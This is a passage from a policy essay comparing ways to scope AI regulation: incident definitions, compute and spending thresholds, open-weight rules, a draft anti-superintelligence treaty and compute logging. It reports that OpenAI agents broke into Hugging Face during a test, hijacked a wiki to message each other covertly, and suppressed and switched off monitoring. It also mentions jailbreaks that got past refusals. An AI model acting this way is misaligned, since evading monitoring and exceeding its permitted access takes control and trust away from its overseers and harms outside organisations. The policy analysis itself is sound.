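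The Commission was also poorly placed to enforce the rule. Its powers to demand documents, test models and impose fines began on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web. A separate case shows how vague the term "undue delay" is. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

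### A lawsuit without a threshold

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a "public nuisance", an old legal category for conduct that endangers or interferes with the community. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

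A nuisance claim doesn't depend on training compute, revenue or a list of incidents, so the state can sue even if a model falls just below a threshold. But a developer can't easily tell in advance what the law requires, and the state normally needs to know about a danger before it can sue. Here it knew largely because Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the incident public. Lawsuits are therefore a poor substitute for reporting, even if this one succeeds.

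### Changing what counts as an incident

The most direct repair is to change the definition that caused the problem. OpenAI asked California to do this in August, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. It wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. According to Constantin, OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

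OpenAI's definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion almost perfectly, but it may be too narrow. As Bonta's lawsuit notes, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. This is at least as worrying as a break-in at another company, because a developer would rely on monitoring to notice the break-in. But the proposed definition might not cover it, because disabling the alerts didn't involve an outside organisation's information.

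Smaller competitors may also be less able to afford such safeguards, according to Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This objection has limited force while SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because few small companies train them. It would be stronger if California also lowered the compute threshold.

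Arnold and Llerena propose a broader definition, under which developers would report events that are unexpected, show advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveal failures of safety and security. Disabling a monitor would qualify. But "unexpected" is a difficult word to use in law, because a company that predicts in an internal memo that its models will try to escape could later claim that an escape was expected. The other two conditions would still cover a serious escape if the law treats each one as sufficient.

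A broad definition would produce many reports about minor events. Arnold and Llerena think this is acceptable if reports take little effort, and suggest that companies combine less urgent incidents into periodic reports. For an urgent incident, companies could send a short notice first and the full account later. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to have the power to ask questions, because existing state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. An official who received only those details would not learn how hard it had been to escape the test environment, one of the main facts needed to judge how alarming the incident was.

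They also warn that if a company has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company can avoid reports by looking less carefully. Compute thresholds don't have this problem, because a company can't reduce its operation count by looking less carefully.

AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December, takes up several of these ideas. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) describes it as extending incident reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. Developers would have to report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. This requirement would have covered OpenAI's prototype if the company had wanted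 to use it for its own work. Legislators would need to decide whether a test counts as internal use. If it doesn't, a company could run the same kind of test again before the assessment was due.

### California's report and "all AI developers"

California's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends much more than incident reporting. Governor Newsom commissioned it in September, and a state agency prepared it with advice from four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the report's main recommendations: state-set standards, independent testing from training to deployment, wider incident reporting, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The report also recommends letting the state cap AI systems' work on their own successors.

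The least clear part of the proposal is whom it would cover, because accounts of it use four phrases that would each cover a different group. In the governor's summary, baseline standards would apply to "all AI developers", independent oversight to "powerful AI models", and shutdown authority to "dangerous systems". According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), developers of "large AI systems" would have to show that they can shut a model down.

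If a rule covers "all AI developers", no developer has to count operations or wait for a test to find out whether it applies. Taken literally, though, the rule includes a student who trains a program to recognise birds. A legislature could make the standards so light that this hardly matters, or make them depend on a model's size and abilities, but then somebody must again choose a compute threshold or write a list of dangerous capabilities. "Developer" also needs a definition. A company that fine-tunes Qwen for customer service may or may not be one, as the dispute over SB 53's definition has already shown.

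To use the shutdown power, officials would have to judge during an emergency that a system is dangerous. That test is reasonable for a model that is attacking a bank, because its conduct is evidence, but much less useful for a model that hasn't yet done anything. A company deciding whether to train a model can't know whether officials will later call it dangerous, but it can at least build and rehearse a way to shut the model down.

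The report has attracted considerable support. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, called it "excellent", and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Anthropic welcomed its attention to independent evaluation. People who share Bailey's view that transparency should come first have reason to object, though the report's answer seems to be that companies' own standards are not good enough.

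Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs so that the labs keep working with them. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the report therefore suggests that state officials consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies hire them. This would remove some of the conflict of interest in today's capability tests, but it would not settle which abilities the auditors should test for.

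### A lower compute threshold for large developers

Anthropic has proposed a federal bill that would cover large developers' models from 10^25 operations. The training figures that Kaplan disclosed are a good argument for this threshold, because some leading models now fall below 10^26. The proposal also has the merit of covering more of Anthropic's own models, although a company with its revenue can comply more easily than most competitors.

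Sacks's objection that the bill would eventually include most of Silicon Valley combines two claims. The first is that many more models will pass 10^25 than 10^26, which is true. Kumar and Manning's forecasts imply about twice as many by the end of 2028. The second is that startups will have to comply. That depends on the definition of a large developer, because the bill would not cover a startup that trained a model above 10^25 unless it also counted as a large developer.

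The developer condition could cover too many companies or too few. If a law sets it at $500 million of revenue and never changes the figure, inflation and growth will gradually bring in more companies, as Sacks fears. If the figure is too high, a small company with an excellent model will be exempt, and the lower compute threshold will have little effect on that model. His objection is therefore more a reason to write the developer condition carefully and review it than to keep the compute threshold at 10^26.

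The Hugging Face incident is a weak argument for this bill, because a federal law with a 10^25 threshold and SB 53's definition of an incident would have left the same gap.

### Covering companies instead of models

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the choice of which companies SB 53 should cover as one of the main decisions in carrying out the law. The report defends SB 53's general approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. It reasons that a government that acts before it has good evidence may lock in bad rules, while one that waits for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. On this view, the law should cover the companies that can supply the most useful evidence, which are not necessarily those whose models took the most compute.

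Several contributors to the report have since changed jobs, including one author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who is now at Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, who is now at OpenAI. Both worked on the report before they moved, but their moves show how small the group of specialists is.

Ball had already argued for a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. The paper proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, instead of individual models. A company could qualify through its yearly spending on AI research and development. The paper compares this with financial regulation, where a supervisor looks at how the whole bank manages risk, not only at whether one loan exceeds a certain size.

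The incident makes their argument look stronger. The failures at OpenAI included the design of the test environment, the decision to switch off safeguards, and the monitoring, none of which is a property of a model. A rule for the company could cover all three, and would apply equally to GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype with no product name. It would also avoid disputes about distillation, synthetic data and fine-tuning, because nobody would need to work out how much compute to attribute to each model.

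SB 53 already does some of this through its revenue tier. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, changes to the bill in the legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition. AB 1 would instead apply its strongest duties to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. That would cover a well-funded laboratory with no product, which SB 53's revenue test leaves out of the stricter tier.

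AB 1's stricter tier would probably cover most established frontier developers but leave some room for a newcomer. At Heim and Koessler's price, adjusted for computing costs halving every two years, a training run of 10^26 operations now costs about $35 million. A company that trains three such models in a year would exceed the $100 million threshold on computing alone, while a startup that trains one and keeps its other costs below $65 million would stay under it.

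A spending trigger still needs definitions. An accountant has to decide whether "frontier AI R&D" includes failed experiments, salaries, chips bought for several years' use, and research on a recommendation system that uses a transformer. A parent company could divide the work among subsidiaries unless the law adds their spending together. The law must also specify which of a covered company's activities matter. Google trains weather models and spam filters as well as Gemini, and assessing every one for catastrophic risk would waste a lot of time. The regulator would soon need to define which models are important, perhaps by their training compute.

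The more serious objection is that a small company might build something dangerous, which algorithmic progress makes more likely every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best while the biggest spenders reach dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues give good reasons to expect that they will, but a law that covered only the biggest spenders would depend on them noticing each danger and on somebody preparing for its spread.

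| Trigger | Known before training? | Main harmless cases included | Main dangerous cases missed | How it ages | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious conduct by a frontier model | No, but the duty to monitor is | Minor escapes, if the definition is broad | Models that do nothing alarming before causing harm | Fairly well, if the definition isn't built around one incident | The developer |
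| 10^25 operations and a large developer | Mostly | Older or weaker models from big companies | Small developers and cheaply trained models | Badly without regular review | The large developer |
| Any AI developer | Yes | Almost everything | Few, if the standards cover the right dangers | Well | Potentially thousands of people and companies |
| Yearly spending on frontier AI | Usually, from the budget | Big companies' harmless projects | Small developers | Badly if costs fall and the figure stays fixed | The company, with its subsidiaries |

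### When safety depends on the setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that nobody can decide whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it, which contradicts an assumption behind most of these triggers. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into revealing a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email from a company may be helping the company's marketing department or a thief. The text can be identical, because the harmful part is often a link that the thief adds afterwards, which an email filter can check but the model can't.

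They therefore want most defences placed where attacks happen, such as in email systems, and want evaluators to ask how much a model adds to what criminals could already do. Their argument supports Hooker's doubts about compute thresholds and also applies to capability thresholds, because even a perfect measure of capability would not distinguish a marketing email from a fraudulent one.

The argument is persuasive for phishing but weaker for rare, extreme harms. If a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, a government would be foolish to rely only on hospitals and suppliers to stop the attack. The same ability can be harmless or lethal depending on which laboratory uses it, which is a reason to control access to the model as well as the materials.

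The Hugging Face incident also falls outside the usual pattern of misuse. OpenAI itself built the dangerous setting, without a criminal asking for help or a customer putting the models there. In one respect this confirms Narayanan and Kapoor's point, because the danger depended on what the models could reach and which safeguards were off, as well as on what the models could do. But it also means that rules for users, or for businesses that deploy AI, would have come too late.

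A rule could address that setting directly by requiring any company that tests a model's hacking abilities with its safeguards off to have someone outside the team check the isolation beforehand. The test itself would trigger the rule, regardless of the model's size or the company's revenue, and a developer would know before starting that the rule applied. Legislators would still have to define a hacking test. Security researchers run small ones every day, often on open-weights models and on a single computer, and an overly broad definition would require them to hire an inspector each time.

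## Open weights: when the regulated model is itself published

Compute and capability thresholds regulate models rather than research papers, but when a developer publishes the model itself, regulating the model also restricts what can be published. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released both a technical report on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If a law had barred the release of models above a threshold that K3 exceeded, Moonshot could still have published the report, which is an ordinary research paper, but not the weights, which are the finished model.

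OpenAI drew the same line in 2019, when it published a paper on GPT-2 and held back the full weights.

### Open-source exemptions in the EU

The EU AI Act eases some of its rules for openly released models. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

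Developers lose the open-source exemption if their licence allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires companies with many users to get an additional licence, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot, although its weights are just as easy to misuse as those of a model that does.

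The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Some of the duties that apply to those models don't suit open models well. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and a developer can hardly report incidents on computers it can't monitor. The risk assessment before release therefore matters most.

Many leading open models have not been large enough to trigger that assessment. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several open and closed models and rated them on its capabilities index:

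| Model | Weights | Training operations | Index rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 (December 2025) | Open | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

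All four open models are far better than the original GPT-4, but only GPT-4 and Grok 4 exceed the EU's training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 has about the same rating as Grok 4, which may have taken 86 times as much compute to train. The Commission could still designate an open model below the threshold, but it would have to act before the release for the designation to do much good.

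Newer open models may exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations. If Kimi K3 used 100 billion parameters (an invented figure) to process each token, its training would reach that total after about 17 trillion tokens.

Someone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards would normally not take on a developer's duties in the EU, because the fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

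### The dispute over SB 1047

California's vetoed SB 1047 had no exemption for open models. Critics argued in 2024 that it would stop companies from releasing large models openly, because a developer can't switch off other people's copies or control how people modify them.

The worry about shutdown was mostly unfounded, at least for the version that the California Legislature passed. Legislators defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a model and the operation of any copies "controlled by a developer". A company would only have needed to be able to turn off its own servers, so a developer that published its weights could have complied easily. But a shutdown would have achieved very little, because copies on other people's computers would have kept running.

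The critics had a better case on modified copies. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that neither a model nor its "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned versions. Before training, developers also had to plan tests that accounted for later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards.

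For a model with dangerous abilities, this rule could have worked as a ban on publishing the weights. A company that offered the model as an online service could reduce the risk by using filters and blocking abusive customers, but a company that released the weights could rely on neither. It might therefore have been unlawful to release the weights of a model that a company could lawfully sell access to. That would have been reasonable for a model that could help cause mass casualties, but developers had good reason to complain that they couldn't know in advance what a court would call unreasonable.

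The definition of a derivative covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, so read literally, it left out the cheap fine-tuning that people use to remove a model's refusals. The developer would still have had to test for such changes, and a court might still have found that releasing the original model enabled the harm.

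### The case for waiting

Two months before the veto, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report considered whether the government should restrict open weights, monitor them or simply promote openness. NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time" but monitor them by collecting evidence, and be ready to respond quickly to specific risks.

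One reason was that open weights make AI available to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals. Another was that the evidence was poor. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" even for someone who could perfectly predict models' future capabilities. NTIA also admitted that its report gave "relatively little insight" into future models.

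This was sensible advice about the models of 2024, but waiting for evidence is riskier with open weights than with most products, because published weights can't be withdrawn. A government that learns of a danger can only restrict later releases. Monitoring therefore has to identify a dangerous ability before any open model has it, for instance by testing closed models, which usually develop such abilities first.

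A US export rule of January 2025, since rescinded, covered closed weights but exempted published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes.

Many companies still want the government to wait before limiting open weights. By August 2026, more than 270 organisations had signed a letter against premature limits, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia also oppose blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A company can oppose blanket bans and still accept restrictions on particular models, and the main disagreement is over these.

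### What an open model adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people could already do with existing technology. If a criminal could already find everything the model would tell them with a search engine, releasing the model adds little risk.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the test. A recent experiment is a good case for applying them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them in an update.

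| Step | Applied to GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal uses a published fix to attack people who don't have it yet |
| Assess the existing risk | Skilled attackers can already do this by hand |
| Assess the existing defences | Browsers update automatically, but only once the update is ready |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | The model made one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each |
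| Ask how hard it is to defend against | The browser's developers could shorten the delay, though they need time to test updates |
| State the uncertainties | Closed models might do the same, and nobody knows how many criminals would try |

The marginal risk in this case seems real but limited. A thousand dollars can replace weeks of a specialist's time, but each attack works only on people who haven't updated their software.

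In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much open models increased several dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that people who disagreed about the risk had often examined different steps in assessing it. For example, one person might show that a model can describe a pathogen, while another points out that a textbook can too.

A regulator using this test would have to be careful about what it counts as already available. Suppose it allows any open model that raises attackers' current success rate by no more than a quarter. Five successive releases that each raise the rate by a fifth would all pass, and together they would make attackers about two and a half times as successful.

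SB 1047 partly avoided this problem. It excluded harms from information that ordinary people could reasonably get elsewhere, but other models covered by the bill didn't count as sources. A developer therefore couldn't have excused a dangerous release by pointing to a competitor's equally large model.

DeepSeek, one of the best-known open developers, compares its models with the best open and closed models, a baseline that moves as those models improve. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company published a risk policy on 3 December that sorts models into three levels in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open model needs only the normal safety assessment. For a model that matches the best open model but not the best closed one, DeepSeek analyses the risk further,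 and an internal committee must approve the release. If a model matches the best closed one, DeepSeek can release its weights only if the analysis shows an ample safety margin.

Each stronger open release, including DeepSeek's own, raises the level at which the extra analysis begins. But the policy also rightly requires DeepSeek to test models meant for open release without the filters used on its online service. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from the company's website by 4 December, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek still intends to follow it.

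### When users can remove the safeguards

Comparing only the abilities of open and closed models understates how much an open release helps criminals, because a closed model's safeguards also limit what they can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can monitor use, ban customers, improve its filters and withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights permanently gives up these controls. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

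DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

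Closed models aren't secure either. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to get around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company can block these once it knows about them.

The marginal-risk test therefore still applies when safeguards can be removed, but it should compare the open model without its safeguards to closed models as criminals can actually use them. By that comparison, an open model may add a lot of risk even if a closed model with the same abilities has been on sale for months.

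The test also has to count defensive uses. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. He is probably right about hospitals, though Hugging Face's experience shows that open models are useful to defenders with the skill to run them.

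### How far behind open models are

Closed models still lead, but estimates of the lead vary with the test. For example, Epoch AI rates the open Kimi K2.5 and the closed Grok 4 about equally overall. But according to the LessWrong discussion of *How far behind are open models*, Kimi K2.5 did worse than Grok 4 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, despite coming out six months later.

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
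|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that task, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, which didn't get as far.

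AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's later figure for GLM-5.3 suggests it may not have narrowed further. Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models at hacking in July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The tests differ too much to establish a trend, but open models were no more than a year behind in any of them.

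Open-weight releases limit what a threshold can do if it applies only to the first developer to reach a dangerous ability. That developer tests its model, adds filters and guards the weights. Perhaps half a year later, another company publishes the weights of a model with similar abilities, and anyone can use it without filters. The first company's safeguards have delayed the danger by about half a year. A tenfold disadvantage in compute would suggest a delay of 15 to 25 months if both companies used the same methods. The delay is much shorter than that, perhaps because open developers learn from closed models through distillation.

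AISI calls the lag "preparation time". Half a year is useful for defending against hacking, since companies with early access to the best closed models can find and fix many flaws in their software. It is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen. The EU may also need about half a year to bring a new compute threshold into force.

A law could also apply to the follower, but a compute threshold may miss it, and the follower may be in another country. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open models are Chinese. EU rules apply to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, but a European regulator can do little about weights already on servers elsewhere. According to The Next Web, the voluntary US scheme for testing models' hacking abilities doesn't cover open models so far.

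China could restrict open-weight models itself. In July President Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

### Are weights easier to scope than papers?

Weights do much better than papers on the first of the five tests. A developer knows when it is about to publish the weights, and by then it has a finished model that it can test for a particular danger. The safety margin still needs to be larger than for a closed model, which its developer can retest and restrict later.

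A rule on all open weights would cover huge numbers of harmless models, such as those that sort photographs or transcribe speech. Excluding them would require a threshold, which would misclassify some models. A compute threshold of 10^25 operations, for example, would have missed Kimi K2.5. A capability threshold would work better, especially for hacking, where testers can watch a model try to break into a simulated network.

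A legislature can update a threshold for future releases, but nobody can reverse the decision to publish a model's weights. A model that was safe to publish in 2026 may become dangerous in 2028 because someone has found a better way to use it. It may also become harmless because defences have improved.

Before a model is released, regulators can easily identify whom to regulate, because somebody has to upload the files. After release, the original developer has no control over the copies, and the people who hold them may be anonymous. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain.

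American constitutional law may also make weights easier to restrict than papers. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. The main reason, given by Rozenshtein (2024) in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, is that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mostly serve as instructions for a machine. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and wants any licensing scheme to include protections for speech in case courts decide that the First Amendment does cover weights.

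If Rozenshtein is right, a US regulator could stop a company from uploading a dangerous model but would find it much harder to block publication of the model's technical report. Another company with enough data and chips could use the report to train a similar model.

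## Proposals that limit research as well as models

If a government can't block a report on how to train a dangerous model, it has to rely on its compute threshold to find anyone who follows the report's instructions. As methods improve, fewer of them will reach the threshold because they can train the model with less compute. Some proposals therefore limit research as well as models, and they are a good test of whether thresholds can replace limits on research.

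### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The strictest of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Barnett studied how little compute many innovations had needed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, including Barnett, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can do so safely, which they think could take decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

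The newer draft sets two limits on training:

| Operations in a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. It would ban training new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations, but people could keep using existing models.

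Countries would also have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this number to fit the training limits. They assume 8-bit precision, at which an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, and 50% utilisation:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

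At that speed, a group with 16 hidden chips could pass the lower limit of 10^22 operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. These times match the paper's figures.

### Why the draft restricts research

The two-year estimate is a poor guide to capability if training methods improve in the meantime. Scher and colleagues use the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^24 operations to train today, a model with the same capability would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The group with 16 chips could then train it in a week without needing permission. If the compute falls sixfold a year, this would happen in about two years and seven months.

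The treaty's members could respond by lowering the chip limit. But if the limit had to fall threefold a year, it would drop from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

They also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about 1.8 years of progress at the usual rate. Governments would have little warning of another discovery like that. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's methods, in which case the caps would hardly matter.

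This is a strong argument, but it applies mainly to bans. A disclosure law such as SB 53 can work with a threshold that is a year or two out of date, because missing a model usually just means a missing report. The same gap would be unacceptable in a treaty that has to prevent every dangerous training run in the world. Whether research limits are worth their drawbacks therefore depends on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify them. Someone who considers the danger remote would see little reason to accept them.

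### What the treaty would count as restricted research

The draft restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make violations of the treaty harder to detect. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they significantly raise capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute required
- ways to spread training over many sites, outside monitored facilities, or to evade the compute limits
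- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Under the proposed treaty, an international body would divide restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they would have to prevent. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research, so the treaty would restrict papers directly. Compute thresholds let governments avoid this kind of rule. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal unless it advanced general capabilities.

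In one respect, the rule is easier to apply than the publication reviews that people discussed in 2018 and 2019. A reviewer only has to judge whether a method improves general-purpose models or makes them cheaper to train, not imagine how criminals might misuse it. The reviewer can often find at least part of the answer in the paper's experiments.

The transformer paper would still have been hard to classify, because a reviewer in 2017 could reasonably have treated it as research on a particular application, translation. A similar paper would be easier to judge today, because it is obvious that a better way to process text can improve general-purpose models.

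Small improvements are harder to regulate. Suppose ten papers each describe a method that makes training 12% more efficient, and the gains multiply. Together they make training 3.1 times as efficient, which is about a year of progress at the rate the treaty is meant to stop. A reviewer looking for "dramatic" gains would approve all ten. A rule that also covered small gains would restrict a large part of machine learning. Scher and colleagues hope for a narrow restriction but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

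One of their checks avoids this difficulty. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, inspectors would verify that the developer used only approved methods. They wouldn't need to read every new paper, since an unfamiliar method in the training code would alert them. But the check wouldn't cover smaller runs, which are enough to develop many new methods.

### Logging and sorting a company's compute

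The main proposals of 2026 are narrower. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to the think tank IFP. They argued that the companies were close to fully automating their research and that this would be dangerous. Automation also gives regulators a new way to limit research, because a company that uses AI agents as researchers needs chips to run the agents as well as their experiments.

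Dean and Larsen designed their scheme to measure this. It has four steps:

1. The company logs each job with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and who ran it. For a research job, it also records the code and data, and any AI agent that started the job. For a customer's request, it records the model and whether the exchange later feeds into training.
2. It converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work, and the company estimates how much of its hardware was idle.
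3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and likely errors. It also describes a random sample of about 30 research projects that it classed as non-capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Larger projects are more likely to appear in the sample of 30. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of the compute in its non-capabilities projects, the chance of sampling at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If it had mislabelled only a hundredth, the chance would be 26%. To catch the mislabelling, someone would also have to recognise it from the company's own description.

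Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as computing that has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The definition covers experiments on algorithms and data, creating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of this. They give an example of how a company under no limits might use its chips:

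| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer exchanges later used for training | 2% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The customer exchanges used for training bring the capabilities share to 66%. In an example of a company under a limit, this share falls to 20% and customers receive 51%.

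Tadepalli's formula for software progress gives a rough estimate of the effect. If research compute falls from 66 units to 20 and research labour stays the same, progress slows to about 58% of its former pace. If AI agents did all the research and their labour fell in proportion to the compute, progress would slow to 30%.

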